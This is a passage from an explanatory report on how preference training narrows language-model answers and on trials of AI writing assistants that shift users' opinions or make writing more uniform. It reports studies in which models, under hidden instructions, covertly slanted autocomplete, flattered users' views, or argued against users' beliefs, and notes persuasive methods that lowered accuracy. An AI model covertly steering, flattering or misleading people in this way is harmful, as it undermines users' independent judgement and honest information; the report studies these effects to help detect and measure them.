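| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Training reduces an idea's share of answers proportionally more when the idea starts out rare. Suppose the reference model proposes school buses in one answer in 50 and more frequent services in the rest, and 40% of raters would choose the school buses. With *β* = 0.1, training reduces the school bus proposal to about one answer in 2,800.

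Typicality bias adds to this. If raters' scores include a bonus of *α* times the logarithm of an answer's reference probability, the same algebra shows that training raises that probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β*, so common answers gain probability at the expense of equally good rare ones. With a power of 2, the 37.5% support for free bus travel in the earlier example would drop to about 26%. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.57 and 0.65, but these figures can't be put directly into the formula, because they are based on the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

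The result describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Raters also disagree partly by mistake. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If one answer is better and each rater has a 20% chance of misjudging it, overweighting the majority improves the model, because the model then gives the better answer almost every time, as a majority vote would. Overweighting does harm when the 20% want something different, as residents with different needs do. A developer could distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference by showing raters the same pair of answers again some weeks later. Raters who made a mistake will often switch, while those with a settled preference mostly won't.

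Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because *β* controls both how close the model stays to the reference and how spread out its answers are. A developer therefore cannot increase one without the other. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate setting for each. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising the average score, and treats the penalty as counteracting it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give the simplest argument for that view. Without a penalty, a model can reach the maximum by always giving one top-scoring answer, even if others score just as well.

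These accounts are compatible. In the formula, a smaller *β* concentrates the answers more, so the penalty restrains the collapse, but too little at the usual settings. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly concludes that common settings already specify a concentrated target. But training need not concentrate the answers. The last stage of training for Olmo's Think model had no KL penalty, and the variety of its answers rose slightly. When all correct answers earn the same reward, a model that keeps several of them can earn as much as a model that keeps one.

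### When fine-tuning leaves too much variety

Training does not always make a model too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues had their four models write programs for coding problems and compared them with programs people had submitted. The two Gemma models' programs were less varied than people's, while the two Qwen models' were more varied. In a separate experiment, they trained thousands of small models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random settings and saw the least data were too varied, and most of those that saw more were too uniform.

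More fine-tuning on human answers corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey responses, all four models came within 10% of human variety on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer responses could make the errors worse. On the General Social Survey, one model that had started close to the human level fell to less than half as many effective choices as people before it recovered.

This helps to explain why Olmo's Think model lost so much variety. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, including how varied they are. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from thousands of people, while Olmo's developers used the output of two similar models, so a model that imitates that output well will produce a narrow range of answers.

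Like the earlier measures, this ratio can stay very close to 1 even if a model completely loses a view that 2% of people hold.

### Whether a next-word predictor must give average answers

A language model predicts a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. If 80% of writers compare time to a river and 20% to a thief, the best predictor gives the river 80% and the thief 20%. Over many answers, the comparison to a thief appears as often as it does among people, and no answer blends the two. A popular argument holds that language models must give average answers because the best prediction of the next word is the average of what people have written, but that premise is wrong.

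Skobelev and colleagues prove a general version of this. The chance that two of a model's answers match differs from the chance that two people's answers match by at most the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. For example, if two people's answers match 30% of the time and the divergence is 0.01, two of the model's answers must match between 20% and 40% of the time. As the model gets better at predicting people's answers, the variety of its own answers must approach theirs.

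The software that draws the tokens can still narrow the answers. In the choice between river and thief, a temperature of 0.5 changes the split from 80/20 to about 94/6, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks river. These effects, like those of preference learning, come from choices developers make in addition to training the model to predict text.

Models also do more than repeat their training text. In 2026 they found new mathematical proofs, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on with the company's model Claude and released in November. The communities that maintain the proof checker Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had written that proof before, so it cannot have been the average of existing ones.

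In mathematics, unlike in a bus consultation, a checker can reject a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. Even so, a model that tries too narrow a range of methods can fail. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which raters mostly preferred one method but only the other leads to the solution, so a model that always tries the preferred method never solves it.

When a question is open and there is no way to check whether an unusual answer is good, a model's default answer will tend to be one that was common in its training text and popular with its raters. Asking several times and taking the most frequent answer won't necessarily help. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model they tested less accurate, because the misconception was often the most frequent answer.

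## Testing whether an assistant changes what one person says and believes

To find out whether an assistant's usual answers influence the people who read them, an investigator has to compare people who used the assistant with similar people who didn't, and check separately for changes in their words and their opinions.

### Designing the trial

If a city suspects that a writing assistant is steering residents toward supporting a new bus route, comparing users with non-users would prove little, because the users may be younger or travel by bus more often. In a sound trial, a computer assigns people to groups at random, so only chance can make the groups differ at the start. The investigator then counts each person in their assigned group, even if they ignored the assistant. Leaving those people out would make the groups differ for reasons other than chance, since people who disagree with an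 assistant are probably more likely to ignore it.

Ideally, one group writes without AI, a second reads a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone, and a third writes with the live assistant. The difference between the first and third groups is the assistant's total effect. Comparing the first and second groups shows how much of that effect comes from reading the arguments, which might have changed people's minds in a leaflet too. If the second and third groups see the same arguments and spend about the same time on the task, any difference between them comes from how the assistant delivers the arguments. To find out whether a slant is responsible, the city also needs a fourth group whose assistant isn't told to take a side.

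The investigator should separately measure what participants write, what they believe and whether they notice the assistant's influence. Judges who don't know which group a writer was in can rate the text. A survey afterwards, without the assistant, shows whether participants' opinions also changed or they only accepted convenient wording. Mixing the question about the bus route with unrelated ones makes it harder for participants to guess the trial's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. Questions about whether the assistant was biased should come last because they reveal the purpose.

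It also helps to ask for opinions beforehand, preferably some weeks earlier, because someone who has just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. The effect is then the change in the assistant group minus the change in the comparison group:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the assistant group's average ratings before and after, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the comparison group's. If support for the route rises from 5.0 to 5.8 with the assistant and from 5.1 to 5.3 without it, the effect is 0.6 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved both groups, such as a news story about the route. Another survey days or weeks later shows whether the change lasted.

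Trials that measure opinion also have to be large. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. A simple comparison needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD, and about 390 per group for an effect of 0.2 SD. If an assistant changes what people think less than what they write, a trial large enough to detect the change in writing may be too small to detect the change in opinion.

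### Autocomplete that takes a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. For the other two groups, OpenAI's model GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one of these groups that social media is good for society, and to the other that it is bad. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing.

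A separate panel of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good for society. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction, so merely having an assistant can't explain the results.

The assistants changed people's opinions less than they changed their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This is an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant's effect was 0.19 SD, while the effect on the text was about 0.5 SD. Anyone who read only the posts would have overestimated how much people's views had changed, and a city that reads only consultation replies could make the same mistake.

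Some participants may have accepted text to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants moved the opinions in the posts by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so this comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that haste explains only part of the effect. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

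Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with their assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. When asked what the study was about, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so it is unlikely that most were trying to please the researchers.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, to avoid making them feel committed to an answer. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, but the assistant had influenced those recollections too. The experiment also lacked a group that read the same arguments as fixed text, and a follow-up survey.

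An overlapping team filled two of these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before they started.

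On a five-point scale, people who received live suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The live suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the information in them can't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of it to people working the biased views into their own writing. Timing and repetition may also matter, because the suggestions keep arriving while people decide what to say, whereas the list appears once at the start.

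Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose not to accept suggestions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the group that wrote alone. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that happened here too, those who accepted nothing probably began further from the AI's position, so the comparison would understate how far they moved.

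The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who received suggestions shifted their opinions toward the AI's, while people who wrote alone didn't. Again, most participants didn't notice. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

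Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. The researchers had expected both to help, since people might be influenced because they don't notice the bias. The experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but a city can't count on a disclaimer beside the text box to protect residents.

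Warnings may work better in conversations than with autocomplete. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before chatting with a model trying to change their views, and found that it gave some protection. One possible reason for the difference is that people can easily see that a chatbot's arguments aren't their own, so those who have read a warning know what to distrust, whereas autocomplete presents its arguments as the rest of the writer's own sentence. This is a guess, since the warnings and tasks also differed.

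### Reacting to ideas before forming them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, to learn how it influenced them. Each person watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

People usually start writing by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before that search had produced anything. One participant recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People considered whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen instead of asking themselves what they thought about social media. Many accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with or that didn't contradict their argument. They then added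 examples from their own lives and changed the wording, but usually kept the main point.

The participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's praise of social media and argued against it, so the assistant still influenced what this person wrote about. A resident with a half-formed idea about school buses could lose it in the same way, without deciding against it.

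Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded, using software to sort the text into 20 topics. The odds that a person would write about a topic were about 4 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. The odds that they would write about it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. The writer's own choice of topic probably explains part of this association, because the assistant continues what the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction is likely to see suggestions about addiction.

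Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections. The assistants changed which topics people raised as well as which side they took.

The timings also fit the interviews. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 of the 250 seconds they spent writing. Much of the time they saved on typing apparently went into reading and judging suggestions.

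This analysis helps explain the 2023 result but doesn't replicate it, because it uses the same sessions. In both parts of the study, the assistant also had a strong slant and made frequent suggestions. A less intrusive assistant might leave people more time to think of their own ideas.

### Assistants with no assigned slant

Ordinary assistants usually have no instructions to argue for one side of a debate. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether such assistants still influence people's values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. One came from a person choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live.

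For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help participants reason without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

After writing each piece of advice, participants read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers grouped the values into four kinds: openness to change (*O*), self-enhancement (*E*), which covers achievement and power, conservation (*C*), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (*T*), which covers concern for others and for the wider world. They then calculated

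personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10

Someone who averages 4.5 on openness, 4 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence scores about −0.2, which means they put slightly more weight on social values than on personal ones.

Compared with reading the fixed text, talking with ChatGPT raised participants' personal focus by 0.43 points, talking with Claude by 0.38 and talking with Gemini by 0.31 (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while ratings for concern for others changed little.

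Although people moved in the same direction, they did not detectably converge in their advice or in which values they put first. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, which may be one reason the advice stayed varied. By the third dilemma, however, people in the conversation groups differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. With only 50 people per group, the trial could have missed moderate convergence of other kinds.

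The conversation itself may not have caused the shift. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the fixed text. The fixed text also only restated considerations already in the dilemma, while the models could raise new ones, so the two groups may have seen different arguments. The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared all of them with the same 50 people.

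Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift goes in this direction because the models share the individualistic leanings of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which other researchers have found in the models' output. But talking through a job offer with a friend might also make people think about ambition. Researchers could test whether the shift has anything to do with AI by adding a group that discusses the dilemma with another person.

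Standard chatbots may have less effect on political attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for the view they already lean toward. In the first of their three experiments, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to challenge them, and another with the standard version. The comparison group chatted about owning dogs and cats, to control for the effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

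*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the challenging version made them 2.28 points less extreme. The standard version didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

That null result is evidence that one short conversation with a standard GPT-4o doesn't make people's existing views more extreme. Their opinions could still have shifted, because extremity measures only how far someone is from the middle of the scale. If the standard chatbot had nudged everyone toward gun control, supporters would have become more extreme and opponents less so, and average extremity might not have changed.

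Asking users whether an assistant seems fair is a poor way to find out whether it influences them. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. People with slanted autocomplete made a similar mistake, noticing the slant more often when it went against their own view. In the study of values, people's ratings of a model did not predict how far their priorities moved.

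### How long the effects last

The shift toward personal focus had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, minutes later. The conversation groups then scored between 0.06 points below and 0.08 points above the comparison group, differences too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of the gap closed because the comparison group's personal focus kept rising, and the rest because the conversation groups fell back almost to their starting point.

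The effects of deliberate persuasion can last much longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Depending on the model, a conversation was 41% or 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This fits the finding that live autocomplete has more influence than a fixed list. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

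Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats designed to shift people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats produced no change.

Influence may be much weaker when people aren't doing a task about the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, even though the researchers had added features to create openings for the subject. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people per group to reliably detect an effect that small. Participants also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using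 it.

A public consultation resembles the autocomplete experiments more than this one, because everyone who replies has to write about the issue. A city that builds a slanted assistant into its reply form therefore has little reason to be reassured by the small effect in everyday use.

| System | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete told to favour one side | Text and opinions | Opinions had shifted right after writing, but nobody measured them later |
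| Chatbot told to persuade | Political opinions | About 40% of the effect remained after a month |
| Chatbot told to validate users | Extremity and certainty of political attitudes | Measured only right after the chat |
| Standard chatbot | No significant change in extremity | Measured only right after the chat |
| Chatbot told to help people reason without taking a side | Value priorities | Largely gone by the next task |

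In these experiments, people's opinions on a particular issue moved toward a chosen side when the system had instructions to argue for that side. Value priorities changed briefly even without such instructions. A model with no instructions can still have leanings from its training, and the autocomplete experiments had no group that used a standard assistant, so they can't show that a standard assistant would be harmless.

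A city that tests a standard assistant should also give one group a deliberately slanted version. If the slanted version changes people's opinions and the standard one doesn't, the standard assistant probably has a smaller effect. If neither version does, the trial may have been too small or its questions too crude to detect any influence.

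## Testing whether people's writing and ideas become more alike

An assistant can improve every reply to a consultation and still reduce the number of ideas the city receives. Suppose five residents would each have proposed something different about the buses, and a reader would have rated each proposal 4 out of 10 for novelty. The assistant instead suggests the school-bus scheme to all five, and they adopt it. A reader who sees any one of the new replies would rate it 7, but the city now has one proposal instead of five. An investigator can't detect this loss by rating replies one at a time and has to compare them with one another.

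### Comparing replies within each group

The investigator randomly assigns people to write with or without AI and gives everyone the same question and a similar word limit. Software then scores how similar each pair of replies is within each group, and the investigator compares the two groups' average scores.

The 435 pairs in a group of 30 people aren't independent. Each reply belongs to 29 pairs, so one unusual reply lowers 29 similarity scores. A standard test that treats the pairs as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is. It is safer to shuffle the labels "AI" and "no AI" among the 60 people several thousand times and recalculate the difference between the groups each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

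Similarity in wording and similarity in ideas need separate measures, because two letters can share the same polished phrasing while one supports the new route and the other opposes it.

| What may converge | How to isolate it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Compare only replies on the same topic | How much sentence length and vocabulary differ between replies |
| Ideas | Reduce each reply to its proposals, in plain words | The effective number of ideas, and which rare ones are missing |
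| Stance | Have judges rate replies without knowing who used AI | The shares for, against and neutral |

If people choose their own topics, the investigator should count those choices separately. Otherwise, a group whose members mostly choose the same topic will look uniform even if they disagree about it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4, a leading model at the time, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third group could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

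Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers who could request one idea and 8.1% higher for those who could request five. Usefulness ratings, which covered how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. The less creative writers, as measured by a test that asks for unrelated words, gained the most, while the most creative gained little.

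To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with stories by people who wrote alone, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one idea from AI and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. The scores of people who wrote alone covered a range of 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These percentages are a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the range depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores.

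Each panel member read six stories, too few to notice that about a hundred writers were drawing on similar suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare the writers' situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, but if all of them use it, readers get a narrower choice of stories.

The people who wrote alone received no ideas from anyone, so the experiment can't show that AI is worse than other shared sources of ideas. An editor who gave the same plot to a hundred writers would also make their stories more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with suggestions drawn from 300 plots that a model had written in ten different personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. The convergence therefore seems to come from giving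 everyone similar suggestions, which AI help doesn't have to do.

### The average effect across studies

De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Work produced with AI was more similar, by a small but statistically significant amount, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the difference. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a score from the AI group would exceed one from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

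The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport. The effect was smaller for very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, and the analysis found no clear differences between open tasks, writing and visual art. Convergence is therefore most likely in tasks like a bus consultation. A defined problem may have a few obvious solutions that a chatbot offers to almost everyone, whereas a paperclip has many possible uses.

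A city shouldn't expect its own consultation to show exactly the average effect. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. Most studies in the meta-analysis used text-based tools, so it provides little evidence about music, for example.

### Whether editing changes only the style

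Many people write their own draft and ask AI to polish it. The largest study of this practice, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026, and a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), summarised the result as more similar styles with no change in overall meaning.

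In one part of the study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. The researchers scored each text's complexity from five features, including how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are. In the main results, which cover 12 combinations of model, instruction and source, the variance in scores between texts fell after rewriting in 11 combinations, by between 16% and 51%, and rose by 23% in the other.

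The evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning is weaker. On an embedding measure, 87% of rewrites had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals, and four of the researchers compared 20 stories with their rewrites and found almost no difference in the information. But texts with little in common can also score high on embedding measures. Doshi and Hauser, who also used embeddings from OpenAI, found an average similarity of 0.83 between stories by people writing alone and AI ideas those people had never seen.

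Sourati and colleagues also compared each text only with its own rewrite. Each rewrite could stay close to its original, yet the rewrites could still become more alike if they all moved toward the same point. A test of whether ideas converge has to compare the rewrites with each other.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM editing changes the meaning of essays. The study used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on them. Three newer models received the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the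 grammar.

Some of that movement may be a change of wording, but in one example the meaning clearly changed too. A student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When told to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

AI may also lead people to take more neutral positions. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who used it heavily, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral. But only 27 people used the model heavily, and they chose to do so themselves. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let AI write the essay.

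Ideas can become more alike even as wording becomes more varied. The clearest evidence comes from *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, in which Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike, both within and between essays. Raters still considered the later essays more creative, even when judging many essays together, apparently because the varied vocabulary impressed them. Three controlled experiments confirmed that using AI can produce this pattern.

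The finding that styles are converging is consistent with each essay using more varied words. If every applicant now uses a wide vocabulary, each essay's words are more varied than before, but the essays differ less in how varied their vocabulary is.

### Losing signs of who wrote a text

AI editing also makes it harder to tell what kind of person wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained software to infer authors' traits from their original writing, then tested it on AI rewrites. For US politicians' speeches, its score for identifying the speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.49. Its score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely better than the 0.24 for guessing. On the rewrites, the software more often mislabelled authors as older, male and Democratic.

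The software had learned only from the originals, so any unfamiliar style could have confused it, even if the rewrites still contained the clues. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) avoided this problem by training one program on texts written with AI and another on texts written without it. The study's 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture.

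When people wrote without AI, the software correctly identified them as Indian or American 90.6% of the time. When people wrote with AI, accuracy fell to 83.5%. It fell much more for the emails, where people had no reason to mention dishes or festivals, from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who had AI were Indian.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To measure how far each group's writing had shifted toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI users in each country with people in the other country who wrote without AI. AI made Indians' writing more similar to Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing more similar to Indians' by 0.12.

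The content changed too. One Indian participant who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, who had AI, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and warmth. Sushi, one of the model's usual first suggestions, appeared in three essays by Indians who had AI and in none by those who didn't. Grammar corrections can't explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries, and the reduction among Indians was not statistically significant.

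The evidence that Indian and American participants' essays became more alike is stronger than the evidence about which group moved toward the other. AI supplied about 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', so the Indians' writing would probably have changed more whichever culture the model favoured. The study's main similarity test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

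### Comparing texts from before and after ChatGPT

Experiments can establish that AI makes texts more alike, but not how much it has changed the writing people publish. To estimate that, Sourati and colleagues examined Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers published from 2018 onward. Variation in the texts' complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

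AI is only one possible cause of the decline in variety. Among the abstracts, the decline began before ChatGPT was released, though it became nearly three times as steep afterwards. Only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release, but the amount of AI-written text among them did not predict later changes in variety. Among the Reddit stories, the amount of AI-written text did predict later changes, with effects spread over 20 months. However, that test estimated 41 coefficients from 62 months of data, so a chance pattern could easily look like a real one.

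Other events can also coincide with a product's release. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions but let universities consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. The ruling gave applicants a new reason to write about similar experiences, and Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants. The researchers' controlled experiments support a role for AI, but don't establish how much of the change in real applications AI caused.

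Comparing users with non-users from the same period would control for such events, but investigators often can't tell who used AI. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* notes that detection software makes mistakes and that people may not admit to using AI. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the text analysis, said in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that non-users are also starting to write like language models. If he is right, comparing users with today's non-users would make the effect of AI look too small.

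### From similar wording to similar thought

In a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that more uniform language also threatens variety in thought. They expect widespread use of the same models to reinforce dominant ways of reasoning and make less common perspectives harder to see. In an interview with the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, Sourati described the outcome as "standardized expressions and thoughts across users".

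The evidence that what people express becomes more alike is stronger than the evidence that their thoughts do. People who use the same template to complain to a landlord don't necessarily think alike. The meta-analysis and the admissions essays show convergence in ideas as well as style, but those are the ideas people submitted, sometimes with a chatbot's help. To show that thinking has converged, researchers need to test people after they have stopped using AI.

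A few studies in the meta-analysis did this by giving people who had used AI a new creative task without it. Their answers were still more alike than those of people who had never had help, though De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. A city could run a similar test by asking participants a week later how to improve its parks. If people who had used AI for the bus question gave a narrower range of proposals than the others, the AI's wording could not be the reason. If their proposals were as varied as everyone else's, AI had probably narrowed their earlier submissions but not their thinking.

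### Whether people will resist sounding alike

*AI与人* ("AI and People"; Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a more hopeful view that *Nature* reported on in September 2026. On this view, people want to be distinctive, and they want this more when they worry that others will mistake their words for a machine's. More and more people avoid phrases that sound like AI. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, adds that new small-scale cultures kept emerging during globalisation even as the number of languages fell.

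There are signs of such a reaction. Fortune (2025) reported that many academics were deliberately avoiding words associated with AI and that some students refused to use it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) treats this avoidance as a possible path of language change in its own right. But reports that some writers avoid certain words don't show that writing as a whole has become more varied again. If everyone avoids the same words, their vocabulary could even become more alike.

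Rewording a chatbot's text also leaves its ideas in place. A resident can delete every phrase that sounds like a chatbot and still send in a reply whose main idea, more frequent buses, came from the chatbot. Researchers who estimate AI use by counting typical AI words would miss this reply.

An experiment could test how much people's desire to be distinctive keeps their writing and ideas varied. All participants would write with the same AI assistant, and a random half would be told beforehand that readers will try to guess which replies came from AI. If that half used more varied words than the others but proposed the same few ideas, the desire to be distinctive would be preserving only variety in style.

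## Checking decisions made with AI advice or by AI agents

To test whether AI changes decisions, investigators have to record the decisions themselves, because people who write alike may still decide differently. They then compare what people choose with and without a chatbot's advice or, if an AI agent makes the choice, compare the agent's choices with the person's own.

### Advice on 30 decisions

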